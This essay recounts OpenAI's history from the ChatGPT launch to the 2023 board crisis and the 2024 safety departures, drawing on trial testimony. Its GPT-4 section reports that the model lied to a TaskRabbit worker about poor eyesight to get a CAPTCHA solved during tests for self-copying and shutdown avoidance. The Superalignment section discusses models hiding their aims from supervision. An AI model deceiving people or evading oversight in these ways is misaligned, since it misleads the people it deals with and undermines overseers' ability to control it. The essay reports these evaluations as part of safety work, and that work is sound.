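### A rumour about Anthropic

By the autumn of 2022 OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 and planned to release it early the next year. Then a rumour spread through the company that Anthropic, which Dario Amodei's group had started, was about to launch a chatbot. The Atlantic reported a year later that in November the leadership told staff OpenAI had to release one within weeks. GPT-4 wasn't ready, so they took an existing model, GPT-3.5, and gave it a chat window.

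The rumour was mistaken. Anthropic had a chatbot, Claude, but was keeping it from the public and released it only in March 2023. OpenAI had hurried its most important launch to compete with a rival that wasn't rushing to release. The Charter had warned that careful laboratories might rush each other in the last stage before AGI, and a false report had caused some of that rushing years earlier.

The decision was less reckless than it sounds, because GPT-3.5 was weaker than GPT-4 and OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions. Executives argued that a chatbot would show them how people talked to a model before GPT-4 arrived. Some employees were still uneasy, because preparations for GPT-4 had already stretched the company and it had not finished building the software it needed to monitor users.

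OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "low-key research preview". Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users in five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated from web traffic that it had 100 million two months after the launch.

The low expectations suggest that OpenAI did not rush out ChatGPT to make money. It was a free research preview planned for 100,000 users, and in December Altman was still writing on Twitter that he would "have to monetize it somehow at some point", as Bove (2023) reported in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*. The hurry came from rivalry. Under the founders' theory, getting ahead of a rival can improve safety because the more careful laboratory should lead. But former OpenAI safety staff ran Anthropic, and it is hard to see how releasing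 a chatbot before they did made anyone safer.

Helen Toner, then a director of the nonprofit, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

### Monitoring a hundred million people

The Atlantic reported that ChatGPT's success led OpenAI to move computing power from research teams to keep the chatbot running, and that its servers still crashed repeatedly. The monitoring software kept failing too. Safety staff taught ChatGPT to refuse more kinds of abusive request but struggled to build a feature to automatically ban people who kept making them.

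In early 2023, OpenAI began selling a faster version of ChatGPT by subscription, and in March it let outside developers build the chatbot's model into their own services. Fraudsters opened accounts in bulk to collect the free credit that came with each one. The fraud was costing OpenAI money and let banned users return under new names, so the company moved some of its few trust-and-safety employees from other kinds of abuse to work on it.

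These failures weaken OpenAI's main defence of its releases, because gradual release only works if the developer can see how the public is using its models. In the first months of 2023 OpenAI had far more public use to learn from than ever before but limited means of studying it, and it released GPT-4 before it had caught up.

### Thirty to fifty people a week

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) gives the fullest account of the hiring. OpenAI had about 300 employees when it launched ChatGPT. Altman wanted to add about 100 in the following year, others wanted more, and they compromised on 250 to 300. By the summer of 2023, 30 to 50 people were joining every week, and at 40 a week OpenAI would have hired the agreed number in about seven weeks.

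Altman, whom critics usually blame for commercialising OpenAI, had warned against hiring too fast. When he advised startups at Y Combinator, his first piece of advice about hiring was not to do it. But he had also approved the products that made OpenAI's hiring necessary. A company that charges millions of people for a service has to keep it running and answer their complaints, which would have been very difficult with 400 employees.

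Longer-serving employees complained to Hao that many of the newcomers didn't fit the mission. OpenAI had once based part of employees' pay on how well they had absorbed the Charter. A manager who has to hire many people quickly has little time to find out what each of them thinks about AGI, and someone hired from a large technology firm to run subscriptions may never have thought about it.

This complaint warrants some caution, because veterans of almost every fast-growing company say that the new people don't understand what made the place special. "Mission" is also a vague word. To an OpenAI researcher it could mean preventing a disaster or building AGI, and a researcher who wanted to build AGI faster might have been just as annoyed by a new marketing department.

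The arithmetic supports the veterans, though. Even the compromise figure meant that about half the staff would have been at OpenAI for less than a year by the end of 2023. These newcomers may have cared about safety as much as the researchers of 2016 had, but they joined a company that investors had just valued at nearly $29 billion, and it offered them a financial stake. The earlier researchers had joined a nonprofit with no shares to give.

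### Microsoft's $10 billion

On 23 January 2023, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion. According to Bove, Microsoft had already invested $3 billion since 2019. KTVU's *Live updates* on the Musk trial date $2 billion of that to 2021.

Documents seen by Fortune set out the terms. After OpenAI's first investors had recovered their capital, Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its own $13 billion. It would then receive 49% until it had made $92 billion, after which its share would pass to the nonprofit. OpenAI would need about $17 billion in profit to give Microsoft the first $13 billion, and roughly another $160 billion to bring Microsoft's total to $92 billion. OpenAI, which had lost more than $500 million in 2022, would therefore have to make nearly $180 billion in profit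 before Microsoft's claim ended. This assumes that the $92 billion includes the first $13 billion. If it doesn't, the total is higher.

Unlike a loan, the deal did not oblige OpenAI to earn this money. If there were no profits, Microsoft would get nothing. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune nevertheless compared the deal to OpenAI lending itself to Microsoft, for a period that depended on "how quickly OpenAI can make money". Bove went further and wrote that Altman's team would effectively hand over control until Microsoft had its capital back "and then some".

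The nonprofit's board could still dismiss the chief executive, and Microsoft could not force a product onto the market, so "control" is too strong a word. According to KTVU, Altman testified in 2026 that if OpenAI decided for safety reasons not to sell some piece of research, Microsoft couldn't sell it either. If his description is accurate, that is an important protection, but OpenAI could use it only by giving up its own revenue from the research.

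Under these terms, the nonprofit would receive most of the profits only after the investors had been paid their agreed returns. A director who hoped to spend those profits on humanity now also had a reason to want OpenAI to earn them quickly, even if she had no financial stake and didn't care whether Microsoft made money.

Musk later said that OpenAI betrayed its donors with this deal. He testified that the investments of 2019 and 2021 had not broken the charity's promises but that "the nonprofit had been looted in 2023". *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony* reports that jurors saw a text message in which Musk called the $10 billion a "bait and switch", and that Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad". Altman then offered him a chance to buy shares. Altman's reply is striking, but a tactful person might say the same to an angry former donor, and he did not say which part felt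 bad.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, was more specific. He testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 without properly working out what it was getting in return (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer said the nonprofit could have had more.

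Schizer's opinion rested on facts that Musk's lawyers had asked him to assume, so it is only as reliable as those facts. But the $200 billion doesn't refute it, because a seller can get too little for one part of an asset even if the part it keeps later becomes valuable. OpenAI's better argument is that nobody else was offering $10 billion. Musk's lawyer suggested to Altman that OpenAI could have asked for donations instead, citing Stanford, which had raised over $3 billion in a year. That is less than a third of Microsoft's reported investment, and Stanford has had more than a century to build up its alumni donors.

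### What Rosie Campbell saw

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified in May 2026 as a witness called by Musk's lawyers. She said that the mission had attracted her to OpenAI, but that the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there, The Mendocino Voice reported.

OpenAI's lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of computing power, like that OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. Campbell acknowledged that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

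This exchange contains much of the disagreement about OpenAI. Campbell was wrong if the mission is to build AGI before somebody worse does, because a laboratory without enormous computers has no chance of being first, but she may have been right if the mission is to make sure that AGI goes well whoever builds it. The Charter supports both readings. It commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, but the mission also counts as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps somebody else succeed.

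Campbell also said that xAI, Musk's own company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. The remark embarrassed Musk's side, which had called her as a witness, and it makes her more believable, since a witness trying to help him would have avoided it. It doesn't weaken what she said about OpenAI, whose approach to safety could have become worse and still been better than xAI's.

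Her account fits the hiring figures, which come from a separate source, but it doesn't show whether safety research had shrunk or the rest of the company had grown. A researcher would see a product-focused company even if her own team stayed the same size while 300 product people joined.

### Seven months with GPT-4

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4 is the best evidence that it would still delay a release for safety. The company finished training the model in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. It said it had spent more than six months of that time making GPT-4 safer.

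OpenAI described the work in a system card, a document that sets out a model's risks and the tests its developer has run. More than 50 outside experts tried to get harmful answers out of GPT-4, on subjects from chemistry to cybersecurity. OpenAI used what they found to train the model to refuse such requests. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, an early version gave suggestions and the released version declined. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with a request for forbidden content.

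The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had started after leaving OpenAI, also tested GPT-4 for loss of control, checking whether it could copy itself to other computers, gather money and avoid being shut down. In one exercise the model told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it had poor eyesight, so that he would solve a CAPTCHA for it. The testers concluded that GPT-4 could not yet manage the whole task. But they had tested earlier versions and could not train the model further to see what it might learn to do.

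The six-month delay was a real sacrifice, and no law required it. OpenAI had one of the most capable models in the world and, for much of that time, offered the public a weaker one. But most of this safety work also improved the product, because no bank or school would have bought a chatbot that gave advice on how to commit mass murder cheaply. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do when a safety step had no commercial benefit.

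OpenAI faced a similar decision in the same months. It had asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the race between laboratories, and they predicted that waiting another six months would slow it. OpenAI published this prediction in the system card and launched anyway. One can defend the choice, since forecasters are often wrong and another delay would have given the lead to somebody else. But slowing the race would have benefited everyone, even though no customer would pay for it. Many of OpenAI's alignment researchers were also uneasy about how fast it was launching.

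The delay was also shorter than it looked, because Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February, five weeks before OpenAI announced the model. Some people in India had used it even earlier.

### The test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India that used an early GPT-4. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board had not approved the test. It became public only in June 2024, when The New York Times reported it with help from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It then reversed itself and said Bing had run a small trial that the board had not reviewed beforehand but approved later.

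In a letter to Altman, US Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan gave the test as their first example of OpenAI's leaders putting profit before safety (Warren and Trahan, 2024). They asked him whether the company had since changed its review process, and requested a list of every time a product had bypassed it.

Microsoft ran the test, so it is an odd example of OpenAI's priorities. It shows that OpenAI could not make its largest investor follow the one safety procedure they shared, which is a different problem and in some ways a worse one. GPT-4 was the most capable model the procedure had yet covered, and nobody has reported that Microsoft faced any penalty for skipping it. Microsoft's denial may have been an honest mistake, but that would mean the company had lost track of which unreleased model it had given to the public.

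Participants in the trial tended to treat lapses like this more as a problem of honesty and oversight than of physical danger. According to Slashdot, Toner testified that the safety of ChatGPT had not been the board's main worry, and spoke instead about Altman's leadership and his relationships with investors. Schizer was asked about a separate allegation, that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had told people it didn't need one. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

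The same reasoning applies to the test in India. GPT-4 was not capable of causing a catastrophe, and the test caused no known serious injuries, but it did harm the review procedure. A review that a company can carry out after release gives no protection against a dangerous model, and the time to find out whether people will respect the procedure is while models are still fairly harmless. On that view, the test in India was a bad sign, but it came early enough to do little harm.

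### The Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its largest public commitment to preventing a catastrophe from future AI. A new Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, would try within four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027.

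Since human judges would not be able to supervise such systems, the team planned to get machines to help. It would first build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as good at this research as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The plan had three stages:

1. Train the system on work that people find hard to judge, by having other AI systems help with the judging. The team would also study how a model behaves on tasks that nobody can supervise.

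2. Check the result, by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.

3. Test the checks themselves. The team would deliberately train some models to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers don't want, and see whether its methods caught them.

The obvious objection to this plan is that it is circular, since one has to trust an AI before giving it the problem of making AI trustworthy. The most convincing part of OpenAI's answer is the third stage, in which researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether their methods detected the misalignment. Success would justify some confidence in the methods. But the researchers would be creating the test cases themselves, and a model that had learned to hide its aims in a way nobody had thought of might not resemble any of them. OpenAI admitted that its assumptions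 could fail if models learned to detect and undermine supervision.

Because the plan replaced human researchers with computers, the promise of computing power mattered more than the number of staff. OpenAI worded that promise in two ways in its announcement. At the top, just after introducing the team, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for aligning superintelligence in general, and said it expected many teams to contribute.

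Under the first wording, the Superalignment team could reasonably expect to get the computers, but under the second, OpenAI could count work that other departments were already doing. Leike gave both versions in one sentence on the podcast, saying that the 20% was for "this effort" and then widening it to alignment in general. Neither wording set a yearly minimum, so OpenAI could also have left most of the 20% to the fourth year and still kept its word. In AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said that 20% "is not a small amount". Fortune later reported that the team never received it.

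Some critics thought research was not enough, however well funded. In *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece published that July, the startup founder Liron Shapira argued that the company should stop rather than rely on the new team. OpenAI had just said in public that it had no way to stop a superintelligence from going rogue, and that one could arrive within the decade. It did not say it would delay building one if the problem was still unsolved at the end of the four years. In a footnote, it said only that it hoped its findings would, in that case, help it and others "plan appropriately".

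The announcement still had substance. OpenAI's chief scientist had made this his main research, and the company had given a number and a deadline that critics could hold it to, when few of its rivals had offered either.

### A smaller share of a larger company

Safety work at OpenAI almost certainly grew in absolute terms over these months. The company tested GPT-4 more thoroughly than any earlier model, and in October 2023 it announced a Preparedness team to measure catastrophic risks. The growth in alignment research is harder to judge. AIwire reported Leike as saying that most of the previous alignment team had moved into Superalignment, so much of the new team had already been working on alignment. OpenAI said that researchers from elsewhere in the company were also joining, and it was advertising for more.

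Even so, the rest of OpenAI was growing much faster. The scalable alignment team may have had only about seven people that spring, and by the summer OpenAI was hiring four to seven times that many every week. The comparison is rough, because the estimate covers only one team and some of the recruits must have worked on safety. But safety teams would have needed several new people each week to keep their share of the company's staff, and there is no sign that this happened.

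A falling share of safety staff matters more for some kinds of safety work than for others. A proof or an experiment is equally useful whether the company has 300 employees or 1,000, and ChatGPT's revenue could in principle have paid for many more experiments. Alignment research could therefore have done well inside a company focused mostly on selling subscriptions, provided it got the computers it needed. But each new product needs somebody to review it, and the teams that stop fraud and abuse fall behind if the number of users grows faster than they do. The Atlantic's reporting suggests that this happened to those teams. A falling share also matters when colleagues disagree about a launch, because more of the people involved have jobs that depend on it going ahead.

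In February 2023, OpenAI said that safety had to advance faster than capabilities, which is a higher standard than absolute growth in safety work. Headcount is an imperfect measure of progress, since a small team can make a large discovery. But a company with this goal would normally add people and computing power to safety faster than to its other work, and in 2023 OpenAI seems to have added people faster to its other work.

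## November 2023: the board dismisses Altman and the staff bring him back

### Six directors and their powers

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit parent had six directors. Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, who chaired the board, worked at the company. The other three were Toner; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur who had joined the board in November 2018; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

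A nonprofit has no owners, so its directors don't answer to shareholders as a company's directors do. Schizer, the law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit's directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, The Mendocino Voice reported. He said choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of their most important duties, and that they may properly dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission.

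OpenAI's investors had no vote on Altman's dismissal. The nonprofit controlled the company they had invested in, and they had agreed in writing that the mission came before their returns. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. The bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any of the others in writing, without a meeting or a warning.

OpenAI's board began 2023 with nine directors, so a majority was five. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd all left that year, which reduced the board to six and a majority to four. Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, and in the partial record published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He said it had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The timing of the dismissal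 therefore depended a lot on who happened to have left the board, and is weak evidence that something alarming had just happened in the laboratory.

### From 17 to 22 November

According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document on Thursday 16 November that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Altman found out on a video call around noon the next day, shortly before everyone else. In its public statement, the board said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and that it no longer had confidence in him, but it gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as a director. He resigned from the company within hours, as did three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

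Microsoft and other investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, and the board discussed the possibility with him. It also discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he didn't know which side had approached the other first. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board and sounded excited, but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all.

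On Sunday, Altman went to OpenAI's office to negotiate. Between that evening and Monday morning, he and Murati exchanged 78 text messages. Around 2.30 a.m. he asked her whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Directionally very bad." The board had decided to replace her as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, whom she described to Altman as "rando twitch guy".

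On Monday 20 November, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and Satya Nadella offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. Nearly all of them signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. By Wednesday 22 November, Altman had an agreement to return as chief executive. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

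### What the directors said under oath

Four of the people most involved later gave sworn accounts in Musk's lawsuit, and none described a single event that made the dismissal necessary. Toner testified that the board acted on a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty and candour, according to The Verge's trial coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

Toner's best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT, which she learned about from screenshots on Twitter. She said it hadn't surprised her, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", and that it led her to think Altman did not want to help the board oversee him. Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern". She is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times,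 *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). But her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

Altman has a partial excuse here, since OpenAI thought it was launching a minor research preview, and a chief executive doesn't normally ask his board about those. That doesn't excuse the other things directors said he had kept from them. They were concerned that he had not disclosed possible conflicts of interest, including his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. Zilis also objected to a proposed deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company that had no product yet and in which Altman and Brockman had both invested.

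McCauley worried about Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior managers. She had joined the board believing that its structure could resist pressure from investors, but that depended on the chief executive telling the directors what was going on. By late 2023, she said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

The most specific charge concerned Toner, who in October 2023 had published a paper that praised Anthropic and included some implied criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. McCauley testified that Altman then lied to another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner removed from the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. This is better evidence than most of what the board had, because McCauley knew firsthand whether she wanted Toner removed. Like Altman,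 Sutskever objected to the paper. He thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he too supported asking Toner to leave.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying". Altman denied it and said he believed he was honest and trustworthy (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### Sutskever's 52 pages

The board's main document was a 52-page memo by Sutskever, which began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. When asked in his deposition what he had thought the directors should do, Sutskever answered, "Termination." He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, in a self-deleting email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

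According to his deposition, Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for a year, but he collected the screenshots because the independent directors asked for them, and most or all came from Murati. This suggests a less thorough effort than Reuters described in its report from the trial, which said he had spent about a year gathering this evidence.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever where each claim in the memo came from. He had written that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Murati had also told him that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, and he didn't ask Brockman. The memo named several people as witnesses. Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him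 to speak to them, and he did not know whether any other director had.

The claim that bears most directly on safety has the same weakness. In a section of the memo concerning GPT-4 Turbo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought of the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Eddy asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board's review, and Sutskever didn't know. He also didn't know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, although in 2023 he had thought he knew. He told her he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

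The memo could still be true. Sutskever said he had learned no new facts that changed his mind, and Murati has since repeated the central charge about the safety review under oath. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had lied to her about the safety standards for a new model. But a great deal of the 52 pages of evidence came from one witness, where a reader would probably imagine many. Sutskever also had his own grievance. Altman had reduced his role that October, and the memo included a complaint that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

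### Was Murati worried about safety?

Several reports of the trial accurately describe Murati as saying that her main concern was disorder, not safety. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a Business Insider report in which she said that her issue with Altman was not about safety but "about Sam creating chaos". Field quotes her as calling her concerns "completely management related". A Bloomberg report says she blamed Musk for the chaos, but this is probably a mistake, since the other reports quote her speaking about Altman.

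Her complaints also predated the crisis. In a September 2022 document, which she apparently gave to Altman, she wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was producing "chaos and churn". She complained that OpenAI talked about focus but in practice tried to do everything fast. According to Field, she also wrote that the goal people cited most was a revenue target of $100 million, and that Altman did not mind how the company reached it. As the executive in charge of the products, she seems to have wanted a better-run product business rather than a less commercial company, since she also complained in the document that doing what users want was not in OpenAI's DNA.

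Still, management and safety problems are harder to separate than Murati's testimony suggests. A chief executive who misreports a colleague's opinion about a safety review has made his technology chief's job harder, and he may also have removed a check on the model. Murati called this a management problem, but a safety researcher could reasonably call the same lie a safety problem.

Murati testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification after they dismissed him. Toner said that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. She testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and had no interest in telling her own team that her conversations with the board had helped to cause it. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that she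 could influence the outcome herself.

### Why nearly everyone signed

Murati's name came first on the letter. By one count, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed it, or about 97%. Field puts the number at more than 750.

Money is the obvious explanation for why the staff wanted Altman back. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, in which employees would sell shares to outside investors. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading it at a valuation of about $86 billion, three times the company's valuation that spring. Ignoring dilution and the cap on returns, an employee whose stake had been worth $1 million in the spring could now expect about $3 million. If the company fell apart, she would get nothing. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

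That must have influenced many employees, but it can't easily account for 97% of them. OpenAI had only about 300 employees when it launched ChatGPT, so most of the 770 had been there for less than a year, and many of them probably had little or nothing to sell. Money explains Sutskever's conduct even less well. He held about $4 billion in vested shares, according to evidence unsealed before the trial, and he put them at risk by voting to dismiss Altman. He testified that he wasn't concerned that weekend about losing his equity. His change of sides by Monday gives reason to doubt that, but if the shares had been his main concern, he wouldn't have taken the risk.

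Microsoft's offer of jobs made the staff's threat to leave believable, though it gave nobody a reason to want OpenAI to survive. The staff could walk out together and keep working for Altman. Their threat would have been much weaker if they had needed to look for work.

Employees also felt pressure from seeing their colleagues sign. Hundreds posted hearts on X in support of Altman, and many added the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people". McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The first hundred people to sign the letter took some risk, but once 600 had signed, it was riskier to be one of the few who hadn't. The last few hundred signatures are therefore much weaker evidence of what employees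 believed than the first few hundred.

Many employees were also loyal to Altman, and the board gave them little reason to reconsider. They had not seen Sutskever's memo. They knew that four people, one of whom ran another company, had dismissed their chief executive for a lack of candour that the four declined to describe. A second statement on Sunday, which accused Altman of a "lack of transparency", was no more specific. In the letter, the staff complained about how Altman was dismissed and about the replacement of Murati within two days. They could hardly dispute the charges without knowing what they were. Sutskever had worked with the staff for eight years but wrongly expected them not to "feel strongly either way".

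The directors had some excuse for their silence, because much of their evidence came from Murati, who was still at the company and didn't want to be linked to that evidence. But they had needed her public support before they acted, and they seem to have assumed she would give it once she had the job. According to Toner, Murati didn't want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, while the board was relying on her to legitimize it.

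People who cared about safety could also have a good reason to sign the letter. If the staff moved to Microsoft, they would build the same models in a company with no Charter and no nonprofit board above it. Rosie Campbell, a safety employee who later testified for Musk's side, reportedly signed because she thought that a collapse into Microsoft would be worse for safety than Altman's return. If so, the number of signatures does not measure how many employees preferred profit.

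Sutskever recalled a meeting in which the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner answered that it would be consistent. The Charter partly supported her, since OpenAI's mission concerns what AGI does for humanity, not whether OpenAI survives. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely 'No'". His argument was stronger. Destroying OpenAI that week would not have slowed AI development much, because the researchers would have taken what they knew to Microsoft, which already had the computers and a licence to the models. Toner's remark was also a serious mistake because she needed the executives' support.

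### Profit against safety, or a failed dismissal?

The idea that profit had defeated safety was circulating within hours. On the day of the dismissal, the journalist Kara Swisher posted that she understood it to be a "misalignment" between the "profit versus nonprofit adherents" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Fortune (2024) called the directors who dismissed Altman a "safety-first board", though in the same sentence it said they had acted because they no longer trusted his candour.

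This reading explains well who won. Investors wanted Altman back, Microsoft had the means to make the staff's threat credible, and the employees had a share sale coming. The directors most associated with concern about AI risk lost their seats. Sutskever had reportedly complained that Altman paid too little attention to the risks of AI (Fortune, 2024), so at least one of the people who voted had safety in mind. The Anthropic talks also suggest that the board cared about safety, since it would otherwise have been less likely to consider handing OpenAI to people who had left over safety.

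But a conflict between safety and profit is a poor explanation for the board's decision to dismiss Altman. None of the four sworn accounts describes the board trying to stop a launch or protect a safety budget. Murati, the source of much of the evidence, said her concerns weren't about safety. Shear, whom the board chose to replace Altman, said publicly that it had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear also said he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. Directors who wanted to stop the company from selling its products are unlikely to have hired him.

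The Anthropic talks are also weaker evidence than they look, because they began after the dismissal, when the board was short of people willing to run the company, and ended very quickly. OpenAI's lawyer pointed to Toner's former employer, Open Philanthropy, and its link to the Amodeis through Holden Karnofsky, apparently to suggest that she had a motive.

On the other reading, the board had stopped believing its chief executive and then handled his dismissal badly. This fits the directors' testimony, the contents of the memo and the lack of any single cause. It also explains the failure without assuming that anyone was greedy. The directors acted in a hurry on second-hand evidence, didn't explain themselves, and then lost their main witness and one of their own votes. Sutskever blamed the rush on the board's inexperience. Murati, who ended up on the other side, similarly testified that the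 board had "not followed a process that could be trusted".

OpenAI's directors cared more about candour than many boards, which put up with a chief executive who tells people what they want to hear as long as the company is tripling in value. The directors had a duty to a mission that included preventing a disaster, and they depended on Altman to tell them how dangerous the models were and whether anyone had reviewed them. McCauley testified that she was worried about the board's oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". For her, being unable to trust Altman was a safety problem, even though no particular model was at issue.

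The board's loss of trust in Altman explains his firing better than money does. Money helps more to explain why the board could not uphold its decision, but the way it handled the firing also contributed. If the board had published five clear examples of why it no longer trusted Altman, and Murati had publicly supported it, it might have kept enough of the staff to uphold the decision. It might still have lost, given what Microsoft was offering.

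### The new board and the outside review

The agreement that brought Altman back created a temporary board of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him and D'Angelo. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Microsoft got an observer who could attend board meetings but not vote.

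Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate and oversaw its work. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. It found that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, and that the board had acted too quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. According to the summary, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The summary also stated that the board had been within its rights to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

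The finding that Altman's conduct did not require the board to dismiss him cleared him of less than it seemed to. A board can have good reason to dismiss a chief executive even when his conduct falls well short of requiring it, so the old board could still have been right. The finding about product safety supports the view that the dismissal was about trust, but it fits poorly with Murati's testimony about the safety review. The public can't see how WilmerHale dealt with that allegation, because OpenAI published only its own summary. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the episode was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but was too far removed by then to judge the investigation.

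After the review, Altman rejoined the board, along with three new outside directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. They had far more experience of running large organisations than Toner or McCauley. Campbell testified that she was concerned because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced.

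The nonprofit still formally controlled the company, and its directors could still dismiss the chief executive without asking an investor. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reported that OpenAI's lawyer had Altman confirm that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors. But any director who now considered voting against Altman knew from the last attempt that the staff and Microsoft could in effect overrule the board. In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called that "its own kind of governance failure".

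## 2024: safety researchers leave and their teams are dissolved

Ilya Sutskever lost his board seat in November 2023 but kept his job. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), he never returned to work and had no part in running the Superalignment team after that month. On 13 May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. Sutskever announced the next day that he was leaving, and Jan Leike, who had led the team with him, resigned the same day.

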